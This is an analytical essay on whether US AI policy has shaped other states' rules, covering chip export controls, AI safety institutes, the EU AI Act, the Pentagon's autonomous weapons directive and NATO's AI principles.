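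The order of events is less clear than this suggests, because the Chinese government had taken up artificial intelligence before the American reports appeared. Min and colleagues describe the 2017 plan as the first state policy in China with "artificial intelligence" in its title. Yet their own list includes a three-year plan for "Internet Plus" and artificial intelligence, which Chinese ministries issued in May 2016. The 2017 plan was much more ambitious, and its drafters may well have studied the American one.

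The plans' shared content is also common, since nearly every country's strategy supports research and many promise to train people. Min and colleagues did not compare the plans' wording, and they cite no official or draft linking the two. The differences are more distinctive, because the Chinese plan covers the whole industrial chain and sets targets for the size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, whereas the American one is a list of research priorities. Later in the article, Min and colleagues write that it is "difficult to say that direct imitation is at work".

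Most of their evidence concerns scientists. They collected 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 and compared the keywords of papers by authors based only in China with those of papers by authors based only in the United States. Their measure, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of keywords two lists share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. For each year of American research, they looked for the year of Chinese research that resembled it most. Chinese papers trailed American work from 2000 to 2009 by an average of 5.6 years. The lag had fallen to one year by 2015 and disappeared by 2018.

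The method itself produces part of that narrowing. The data stop in 2019, so Chinese work that followed American research from 2018 could appear at most one year later. Even if the trend is real, it shows researchers taking up topics they could read about in open journals or had worked on abroad, not a ministry copying a policy. Min and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that policy had driven the growth in Chinese papers.

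Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2025) say in *Entangled Narratives* that their results challenge explanations based on geopolitical competition and imitation. For China, competition still seems more plausible than imitation. A government that wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 has a strong reason to respond when its main competitor publishes a plan, even if it borrows little from that plan.

### Chips, standards and institutes

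Other states can freely copy a published American AI strategy, but the US government can attach conditions to the sale of advanced AI chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and the machines that make them contain American technology.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules would have achieved much less if Dutch and Japanese companies had gone on selling similar equipment. Both governments agreed to restrictions in early 2023 after talks with Washington, and both had brought in national rules by that September. The Dutch government had already withheld an export licence for the most advanced machines of the Dutch company ASML in 2019, after American lobbying.

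This is much better evidence of American influence than similarity between strategies. The United States asked for a specific policy, and the companies concerned relied on American parts and customers. The case fits coercion best, though the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own worries about China and presented the rules as their own decisions. Without American pressure, they might still have restricted some sales, but probably not of these machines at that time.

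In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration went further and issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers by their access to chips. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including Poland, a NATO member, were in the middle tier and faced limits, which companies could raise by meeting American security standards. This was coercion on a nearly global scale, with access to chips as the reward for adopting American safeguards. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

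The United States bargained with individual governments instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Under American pressure, G42 had already dropped Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments by early 2024. Here too, the change closely followed American leverage, although it was a change in a company's conduct rather than in a country's law.

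American policy on selling chips to China changed several times. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December, Trump said that China could buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20. The United States loosened its rules on chips but kept those on chipmaking machines, so this reversal doesn't show whether the Dutch and Japanese rules on those machines depend on American ones.

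The American AI Exports Program uses rewards to influence other states. Trump ordered it in July 2025 to help consortia of American companies sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips and data systems to models and applications, with federal support for financing. Its declared aim is to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from American adversaries. Such rewards are a mild form of coercion, and the program also competes with China for customers. It directly spreads American technology, and a buyer may accept American security terms as part of the deal but can still choose its own AI strategy.

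The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets technical standards, has no such leverage. In January 2023 it published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations on governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. NIST and the Singaporean authorities then published a "crosswalk" that matches the framework item by item with AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, and Japan later did something similar with its own guidelines. These documented exchanges suggest that specialists learn from one another, but it is not clear that much copying took place. Singapore had launched AI Verify in 2022, before NIST finished its framework, and the American definition of an AI system is adapted from those of the OECD and an international standards body. Some of the resemblance between national frameworks therefore comes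 from a common source.

Britain was the first country to announce an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce earlier in 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in late October. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one days later. Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed by the end of 2024, when an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco.

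The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, so each had many chances to learn from the other. For the later institutes, emulation seems at least as likely as learning, because creating an institute let a government join the network before anyone could know whether such testing prevented harm. Under either explanation, it would be odd to say that the idea spread from the United States.

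Both founders later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Britain was again first, but it may well have been following the United States. Three days before the British announcement, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and both countries declined to sign the summit's declaration. The Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes kept their names that year, which suggests they did not depend on Washington's approval.

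### An American tool in Chinese hands

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website or app. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

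The American rule of January 2025 looks rather similar. Besides limiting chips, it would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. It exempted models with public weights and did not restrict ordinary use through an online service. If Beijing borrowed from this rule, it borrowed from one that Washington had abandoned before it took effect.

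But the similarities are not very distinctive. Export controls commonly exempt public information, since there is little point in licensing what anyone can download. China also has a precedent of its own. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. The rare-earth rules that China announced in October 2025 and suspended a month later are better evidence of borrowing. They claimed authority over goods made abroad that contained small amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules do over foreign chips made using American technology.

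China has probably learned from the United States how far export controls can reach, but rivalry explains its decision to apply them to AI better than admiration does. Once a state competing with the United States has technology that others want, it has reason to use that technology as the United States does. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse is one of its aims.

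### The European Union as the model

Many scholars would expect the rules that others copy to come from the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The EU's market is so large that foreign companies adjust to its rules for the sake of access, with no threat needed. They may then apply the same rules elsewhere because one standard is cheaper than several. Governments may also copy European laws, which could be learning or emulation.

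The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. That December, South Korea passed an AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category that resembles the EU's "high-risk" one, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk categories. The United States had no comparable federal law to copy. The EU is therefore the more likely model for binding rules on civil AI, though a government might also decide independently to regulate riskier uses more strictly.

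The strategies partly support this account. In the 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, the topic most prominent in the EU's documents also appeared in those of 30 countries, 11 of them outside the Union, including Australia, India and Saudi Arabia. No American topic spread that widely. But the EU topic's characteristic words concern programmes, ministries, digitalisation and labour markets, so it may reflect how European officials write more than anything in the AI Act.

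Singh and colleagues see the EU as the clearest case of influence, because it asked its members to draft AI plans in 2019 and many did so afterwards. They also call this influence mutual. Finland, France and Germany had strategies before the request. Faveri and Bhasin found that members agree closely with the European Commission on regulation and economic goals, but put less weight on diversity and inclusion. The document they describe as the EU's regional strategy dates from 2025, after most members had published theirs, so some of the agreement may have come from members influencing the EU.

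Faveri and Bhasin found an even closer match between the African Union and its members. They suggest that governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's strategy as a template. This is possible for Kenya and Nigeria, but Mauritius published a strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021, before the African Union adopted its own in 2024.

The European model has also come under pressure within the EU. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% were considering stopping their work on AI or moving abroad. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal looks like an attempt to compete with the United States and China for business.

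### Building at home instead

Pressure can also drive other countries away. Workman (2026), in *Are U.S. AI Policies Strengthening Security or Weakening Global Influence?*, argues that export controls make American technology look like a means of political coercion. Governments may then build their own AI or turn to China, which presents itself as a partner. China offers training workshops to developing countries and in 2024 sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity. If Workman is right, coercion brings compliance in the short run but weakens American influence later.

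Workman's article is a short opinion piece and offers no data on what governments have bought or built. Faveri and Bhasin give its argument some support, noting that newer strategies put more weight on computing power and national control of data as geopolitical tensions rise. But they did not code these items, so they cannot say how many countries have made this shift or when. The wish for independence is also older than the American chip restrictions. France's 2018 strategy, published more than four years before them, aimed to keep Europe from depending on American and Chinese AI. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) treats control over AI infrastructure as something states generally seek, which would give them a reason to build at home even without American threats.

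Few governments have chosen between the United States and China. Tran studied South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skills and ties to both sides. Tran says they delay commitments, align with one power on some issues only, and act as go-betweens on standards. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, is more pessimistic about poorer countries, and argues that those with little capacity come under pressure to adopt an American, Chinese or UN-led model. Singh counters in a Project Syndicate essay that weaker states also learn from one another, citing India Stack, India's system for digital identity and payments, which many developing countries are imitating. These accounts may describe different countries, since a government needs engineers and money before it can play the powers off against each other.

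Hardware limits all of these states' AI strategies. The United Arab Emirates has trained its own language models, Falcon, and its national ambitions for AI draw little on American documents. But the Emirati company G42 had to give up Chinese equipment and accept American security terms to get the chips it wanted.

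## What the American rules on autonomous weapons say

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban them or require a "human in the loop", a phrase it never uses. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against drones, wrongly said that Pentagon policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. Two months later General Mike Murray, then the head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal attack on a person had to have a human in the decision, and that he thought this line was well within current policy. He may only have meant that his own line was compatible with the policy, but the news outlet that reported his remarks called it official policy. CSIS quoted Pelini, Murray and the news outlet in 2022 to correct them.

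The mistake can make American influence harder to trace. A foreign ministry that trusted such remarks could require a human in the loop and believe it was following the Pentagon, although its rule would be stricter than the American one. Comparing the two texts would not reveal that the United States had influenced the ministry.

### Which weapons the rules cover

The current version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not their effects are lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles such as surveillance drones. The exclusion of mines does not fit the idea behind the directive, because a mine, like an autonomous weapon, can attack without any further human decision.

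Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how the armed forces intend to use it. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the targets an operator chose. *A human touch* (Saxon, 2016) describes an American anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles after an aircraft releases it, then identify and destroy a ship without human oversight. The United States calls this missile semi-autonomous, and Saxon concludes that the distinction is becoming hard to draw. Outsiders would also find it hard to check how a missile should be classified, because two identical missiles could fall into different categories if their crews followed different procedures.

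### When people exercise judgment

Under the American standard, a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the policy's earlier version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his annotated copy of the new one, that the phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. But neither version defines "appropriate" or makes clear who decides what it means, as Human Rights Watch complains.

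The US government defended this flexibility in a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018. It argued that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The directive fits this reading because it refers to commanders as well as operators, and because officials reviewing a weapon must consider how the armed forces plan to use it.

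A warship's missile defence shows the appeal of this argument. An operator who had to approve twenty shots a minute would probably approve them all without thinking. The captain may use more judgment earlier, when checking that no airliners are nearby and deciding to switch on the automatic mode.

The argument gets weaker as a weapon searches for longer and over a larger area. The captain knows roughly what will be around the ship for the next few minutes, but a commander who sends a drone to hunt over a province for six hours cannot know who will drive through it. The Red Cross makes much the same objection to autonomous weapons in general. The 2023 text requires an attack to stay within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field a weapon with no limit on either. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could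 intend a very large area.

Saxon argues that as weapons get faster, armed forces will come under pressure to use that speed for military advantage, and the requirement of human judgment will eventually become irrelevant. The directive still contains that requirement ten years later, but this doesn't show that operators have time to exercise such judgment.

### Testing and senior approval

Before a weapon enters service, it must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and the relevant staff must be able to examine and explain the technology and data behind it. Later software changes require more testing. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising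 failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Early research does not need this approval, because formal development begins only after the first design work. A prototype needs approval if the armed forces want to use it in real operations.

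Four classes of weapon can skip the senior review, though the standard of human judgment and the testing rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
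- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming

This list makes Pelini's mistake more striking, because his office was developing ways to shoot down drones. A supervised weapon that defends a base against drones can be autonomous without the senior review.

### One weapon's route through the review

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone. A soldier draws a ten-by-ten-kilometre box on a map and sets a one-hour time limit. The drone flies there, searches with a camera for one model of mobile missile launcher and dives into the first one it finds. Nobody confirms the target. The directive sets out the steps such a drone would go through.

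The directive applies because the drone is armed and nobody steers it by hand, so officials have to classify it. If the soldier had sent it after a particular column of launchers, it would be semi-autonomous, because that is a specific target group. The soldier instead gave it a model of launcher to attack, which is not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. Even if it could work in both ways, the autonomous mode would be enough to require a review. None of the four exemptions applies, because the drone is for attack rather than defence and carries explosives.

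Before development, the three officials must verify seven points. The commander and the soldier must be able to exercise appropriate judgment, given how the Army plans to use the drone. The hour and the box must match their intentions, and the design must account for the risk to anything other than a launcher. The officials also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, the plans for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review. They might accept the drone for open desert but not for towns, where a lorry with a crane could look like a launcher from above.

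Suppose the drone attacks a crane lorry once in every fifty trial flights. The directive does not specify whether this rate is acceptable, so the officials must judge that before the drone enters service. They must also judge seven other points, including whether operators are adequately trained, whether engineers have shown that they can quickly reprogram the drone if it goes wrong, and whether lawyers have finished their review.

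If all three officials approve, the Army can field a weapon that picks its own targets without a person approving the strike. The department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the directive does not require a person to watch every flight. If the Army later wants to use the drone against a substantially different kind of target, it must get both approvals again.

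The Army could also avoid the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver covers only that review, so the standard of human judgment, the testing rules and the Army's duty to arrange a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive, would still apply. But nobody outside the Army would necessarily check that it had followed them before it used the drone.

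### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in the 2023 revision, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote *The Diffusion of Military Power*, was the Pentagon official in charge of the update. Breaking Defense reported that he called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

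The two texts bear him out on the main points, but some of the details matter:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Also networked weapons stationed away from the base, and those defending uncrewed craft |
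| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses its radio link | Must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |
| Modified weapons | No rule on fresh approval | Fresh approval if they differ substantially |
| Points for senior officials to verify | 11 | 14 |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials | Any one of four officials |

The revision made the process clearer. It set up a working group to advise on which weapons need approval, and it defined "specific target group". Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification because it helps settle what an autonomous weapon is. The revision also added the department's 2020 AI principles. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official said that AI would probably play a growing part in weapons, although not every autonomous weapon would use it.

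The revision loosened the rules for defensive weapons. Under the old exemption, people were close to the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the department can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that the weapon does not have to be responding to a sudden or massed attack.

The missing rule about lost radio links probably matters less. A drone that picked new targets after losing contact would be an autonomous weapon, so it would need senior approval unless it was exempt. That requirement is weaker than an absolute design rule, but the 2012 directive also let officials approve autonomous weapons.

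Human Rights Watch found other wording changes troubling. The 2012 text required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new text requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this requirement is softer. The revision also replaced "shall" with "will", a change that a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide.

The group's complaint about the word "control" is less convincing. The new text drops several references to it, but those passages concerned losing control of a weapon to unauthorised people, such as hackers. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires the operator to keep control over which targets it attacks. However, American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word in the Geneva talks, where many governments prefer "meaningful human control", and the official told campaigners that "control" had raised questions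 about how it differed from "judgment". That remark suggests the department wanted to keep the two ideas separate, even if it changed little of substance.

Human Rights Watch also worried that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" might exclude attacks that hit the intended target but harm civilians indirectly. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers part of the objection.

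### A review that nobody had used

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Three years later CSIS wrote that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through it, and took this as strong proof of how demanding the review was. Other explanations are that many existing weapons are exempt and that the armed forces have an incentive to classify new ones as semi-autonomous. CSIS's example of Pelini also suggests that some officers may never have proposed an autonomous weapon because they thought the policy forbade it.

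It is not known whether any weapon has gone through the review since. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked in January 2023, the official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent, partly so that outsiders can tell who decides whether a weapon needs one.

Other governments can read the directive, but because of this secrecy they cannot see which weapons the officials rejected, what they made engineers change or how often they granted waivers. A state that copied the directive in its first decade had no results to learn from, so emulation explains such copying better than learning does.

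More broadly, Human Rights Watch objects that the directive binds only one department and does not cover police, border agencies or the CIA. The directive also prohibits nothing outright, so even a weapon that selects people as targets is allowed if the senior officials approve it. The group wants to ban such weapons, along with any that operate without meaningful human control.

The directive also does little to spread its standard abroad. It requires foreign sales of autonomous weapons to go through the department's existing procedures for protecting technology, but does not require buyers to promise to exercise appropriate human judgment. The United States could use arms sales to spread its rules, much as it used chip sales to spread its security requirements, but it would have to do so through something other than the directive.

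### The rule in 2026

Some senior American defence leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon could develop them without changing the directive. But in 2026 the Trump administration decided to change it, after a dispute with one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

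In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The dispute shows that a private contract restricted autonomous weapons more tightly than the directive did. If American law or policy had banned fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had much less reason to object to that safeguard.

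President Donald Trump addressed both the contracts and the directive on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and orders a yearly review of it. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable and that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention human judgment, so it does not require the department to keep or drop the existing standard.

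CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The department's directives already had to be updated or cancelled within ten years, as Human Rights Watch noted, but an annual review is much more frequent. It could make the American rule harder for other states to follow, because a ministry that takes two years to adapt the text might find that the Pentagon has already changed it twice.

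The revision is likely to address definitions. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the department treat a whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would cover cases where software in one place picks a target and a missile somewhere else attacks it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but also sees the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is as a critical gap.

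Senator Ruben Gallego was more concerned about the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. Host countries might then restrict American access to bases or airspace, so an adversary would have a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with a weapon. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Allied governments therefore have a direct stake in the American rule, even if they don't copy it.

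The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It has meanwhile set deadlines for organising a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Congress has considered putting the standard into law. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would require the department to ensure that its personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This is slightly stronger than the directive, which only requires designers to make such judgment possible. The draft also adds "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, the central phrase in a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026)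 describes the provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force.

The draft specifies much of what the directive leaves open. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to send its operators enough data to monitor it, and would also have to record how it selected its targets. The department would have to record failures and near misses.

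The Senate draft comes close to requiring a human on the loop, though not in the loop. Under the 2023 directive, officials could approve the imaginary Army drone even if it flew beyond radio range, as long as they were satisfied with its time limit, its area of operation and its testing. Under the Senate draft, a drone that nobody could supervise or stop would probably be illegal.

However, the Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon office that would have to check the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so the stricter rules might go largely unenforced. The draft's separate ban on using AI for nuclear launch decisions falls outside the directive's subject.

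The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the bill. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still had to pass both chambers. The Senate committee's wording will bind the Pentagon only if it is in a final bill that becomes law.

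## How American principles entered allied defence policy

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but armed forces also use AI to read satellite images, plan supplies and predict when an engine will fail. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its uses of AI. Twenty months later NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, adopted six principles that closely resemble them. NATO is therefore probably the best place to look for evidence that American rules on military AI have shaped those of other governments.

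### Two lists of principles

The U.S. Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, spent 15 months consulting experts, companies and the public before recommending five AI principles in October 2019. The U.S. Department of Defense edited the principles before adopting them, and published the final wording in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. NATO published its own list of principles in October 2021, in a summary of its first AI strategy.

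| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| No separate principle | Lawfulness | New, and covers humanitarian and human rights law |
| Responsible: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Same phrase, with accountability added |
| Equitable: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation | New name, moved to the end, with data sets added |
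| Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data | Explainability and traceability | Longer name, with checks by NATO or national bodies added |
| Reliable: well-defined uses, with testing throughout a system's life | Reliability | "Robustness" replaces "effectiveness", and certification is new |
| Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and switch a system off | Governability | Both abilities kept, with "appropriate human-machine interaction" added |

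NATO's list includes all five American principles, but the matching headings alone are weak evidence that NATO took them from the United States. OODA Loop's *NATO and US DoD AI strategies align with over 80 international declarations* reports that both lists agree with many other statements on AI ethics. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles Primary Document* acknowledges that other organisations had produced such principles before the Pentagon did. NATO could have drawn the same themes from these other statements without consulting the American list.

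The wording under the headings is much harder to explain as independent drafting. Two committees might well both ask for reliable AI, but they would be unlikely to write the same sentence about it. Both versions of the reliability principle call for "explicit, well-defined" uses, then make a system's safety and security "subject to testing and assurance" within those uses across its entire life cycle.

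NATO's drafters probably worked from the version of the principles that the Pentagon adopted, rather than the board's 2019 version. That earlier version, as quoted in ANSI's *Defense Innovation Board report on AI features ethics principles recommendations* (2019), asked people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and to "avoid" unintended bias. The Pentagon added "and care" to the first phrase and changed "avoid" to "minimize", and NATO's list has both changes. The phrase about judgment goes back to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the 2012 directive.

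In 2020 a NATO research group took up another phrase, "meaningful human control", and suggested using it for military AI in general, not just for weapons. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, describes this work and thought the term might come to feature in NATO's efforts. NATO's principles use the American phrase instead. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States had to agree to the text, and American objections to the word "control" may have influenced the wording as much as any admiration for the Pentagon's list.

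NATO's additions to the American principles point to other sources. NATO listed lawfulness as a separate principle, as did French and Australian documents, while the Pentagon treated it as a starting point and left it off its list. NATO also used the term "human-machine interaction", which comes from the guiding principles that governments endorsed at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2019. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares those guiding principles with the American and NATO lists. NATO's summary credits "Allied approaches" and work in international forums, and does not single out the United States.

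### "Not an accident"

In June 2023 Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had led the revision of the directive, said that NATO's principles were very similar to the American ones and that this was "not an accident". *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Clark's article for the Pentagon's own news service, presents the remark as a sign that American leadership was driving other countries' policies.

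Horowitz made a weaker claim in his next sentence, saying that the likeness reflected "common values and perspective", which would explain it even without any copying. He also had a reason to stress American leadership, since he was seeking foreign support for the Political Declaration, the American statement on military AI that he had written. His remark is therefore weaker evidence than the two texts.

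The order of events supports the case for American influence, but NATO wanted common rules before the Pentagon had adopted any. In 2018 General Denis Mercier, one of NATO's two top commanders, warned its leaders that legal, ethical and political differences between allies could "endanger our capacity to operate together". In October 2019 the allies agreed on a plan for new technologies that mentioned legal and ethical norms. The Pentagon's list of principles can therefore explain only the content of NATO's rules.

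In August 2021, two months before NATO published its strategy, Stanley-Lockman found that the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for military AI. This is hard to reconcile with NATO's remark that some allies already had national principles. Harper had likewise reported in *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* (2020) that some of the Pentagon's partners had developed their own. NATO and Harper may have meant the advisory papers and technical reports that several allies had. But the American list was the only finished one approved by a defence ministry that NATO could have consulted.

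Governments also had many chances to share the text with each other. Officials from "close partner nations" took part in the Defense Innovation Board's consultations, including the monthly meetings of the Pentagon's working group on the principles, so some allies may have helped to write the list they later adopted. Still, the dates, the wording and the contacts make it very likely that NATO's drafters adapted the American list.

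### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon actively promoted its AI principles to other countries. On 15 and 16 September 2020 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office in charge of applying the principles, held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense. About 100 officials from 13 countries met online. Seven of the countries were in NATO, namely the United States, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway. The others were Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO, and Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

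JAIC (2020) reported that the talks covered ethical principles and how to build them into AI development, and that it hoped to share data and develop systems jointly later. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* says the purpose was to "socialize" the Pentagon's principles, or get other militaries used to them. According to Opinio Juris' *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* (2020), the United States also wanted to keep its lead over China and Russia by offering an alternative to working with them. Mark Beall, the JAIC's chief of strategy and policy, denied that the group was meant to counter anyone.

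*13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (Breaking Defense, 2020) reported that the countries attending were those that had responded most eagerly to the JAIC's approaches. This makes the Partnership's effect difficult to measure. If its members later wrote policies like the American one, the meetings may have persuaded them, or they may have attended because they already held similar views.

Singapore's defence ministry prepared preliminary principles in March 2021, which call for military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Liivoja notes that these terms mirror the American, British and NATO ones, though Singapore concentrates more on managing risk. Singapore joined the Partnership two months later, along with Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the membership to 16 (JAIC, 2021). Membership therefore cannot have caused the resemblance, although Singapore's officials had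 surely read the American list.

The Partnership can't have been the main way the principles reached NATO either. Even after Germany and the Netherlands joined, only nine of NATO's 30 members belonged to it, including the United States. The other 21 accepted the principles through NATO itself, where American officials sit on committees with officials from the other members.

### Why allies want the same rules

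Allied forces need to be interoperable, meaning able to understand each other well enough to fight together. The usual examples are radios and ammunition, but forces that share information produced by AI also need to understand the rules for testing and checking it. Suppose an American program marks a vehicle as a likely missile launcher and passes its position to a Danish aircraft. The Danish commander has to know how the Americans tested the program and whether anyone checked the result. If Danish rules require a check that American rules do not, the aircraft may have to turn down the target, and the coalition then loses time or has to act without the Danes.

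CEPA's *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability* warned that without common principles, NATO members might field systems that interfere with joint operations. Both sides gain from agreement, but smaller allies have more reason to adjust. Denmark would find it hard to fight a large war without American forces, whereas the United States could replace a few Danish aircraft. The result is similar to the Brussels effect, but the incentive is access to American operations rather than to the European market. Denmark has reason to adopt the American rule without being threatened, even if a better rule is available, because its largest partner uses it.

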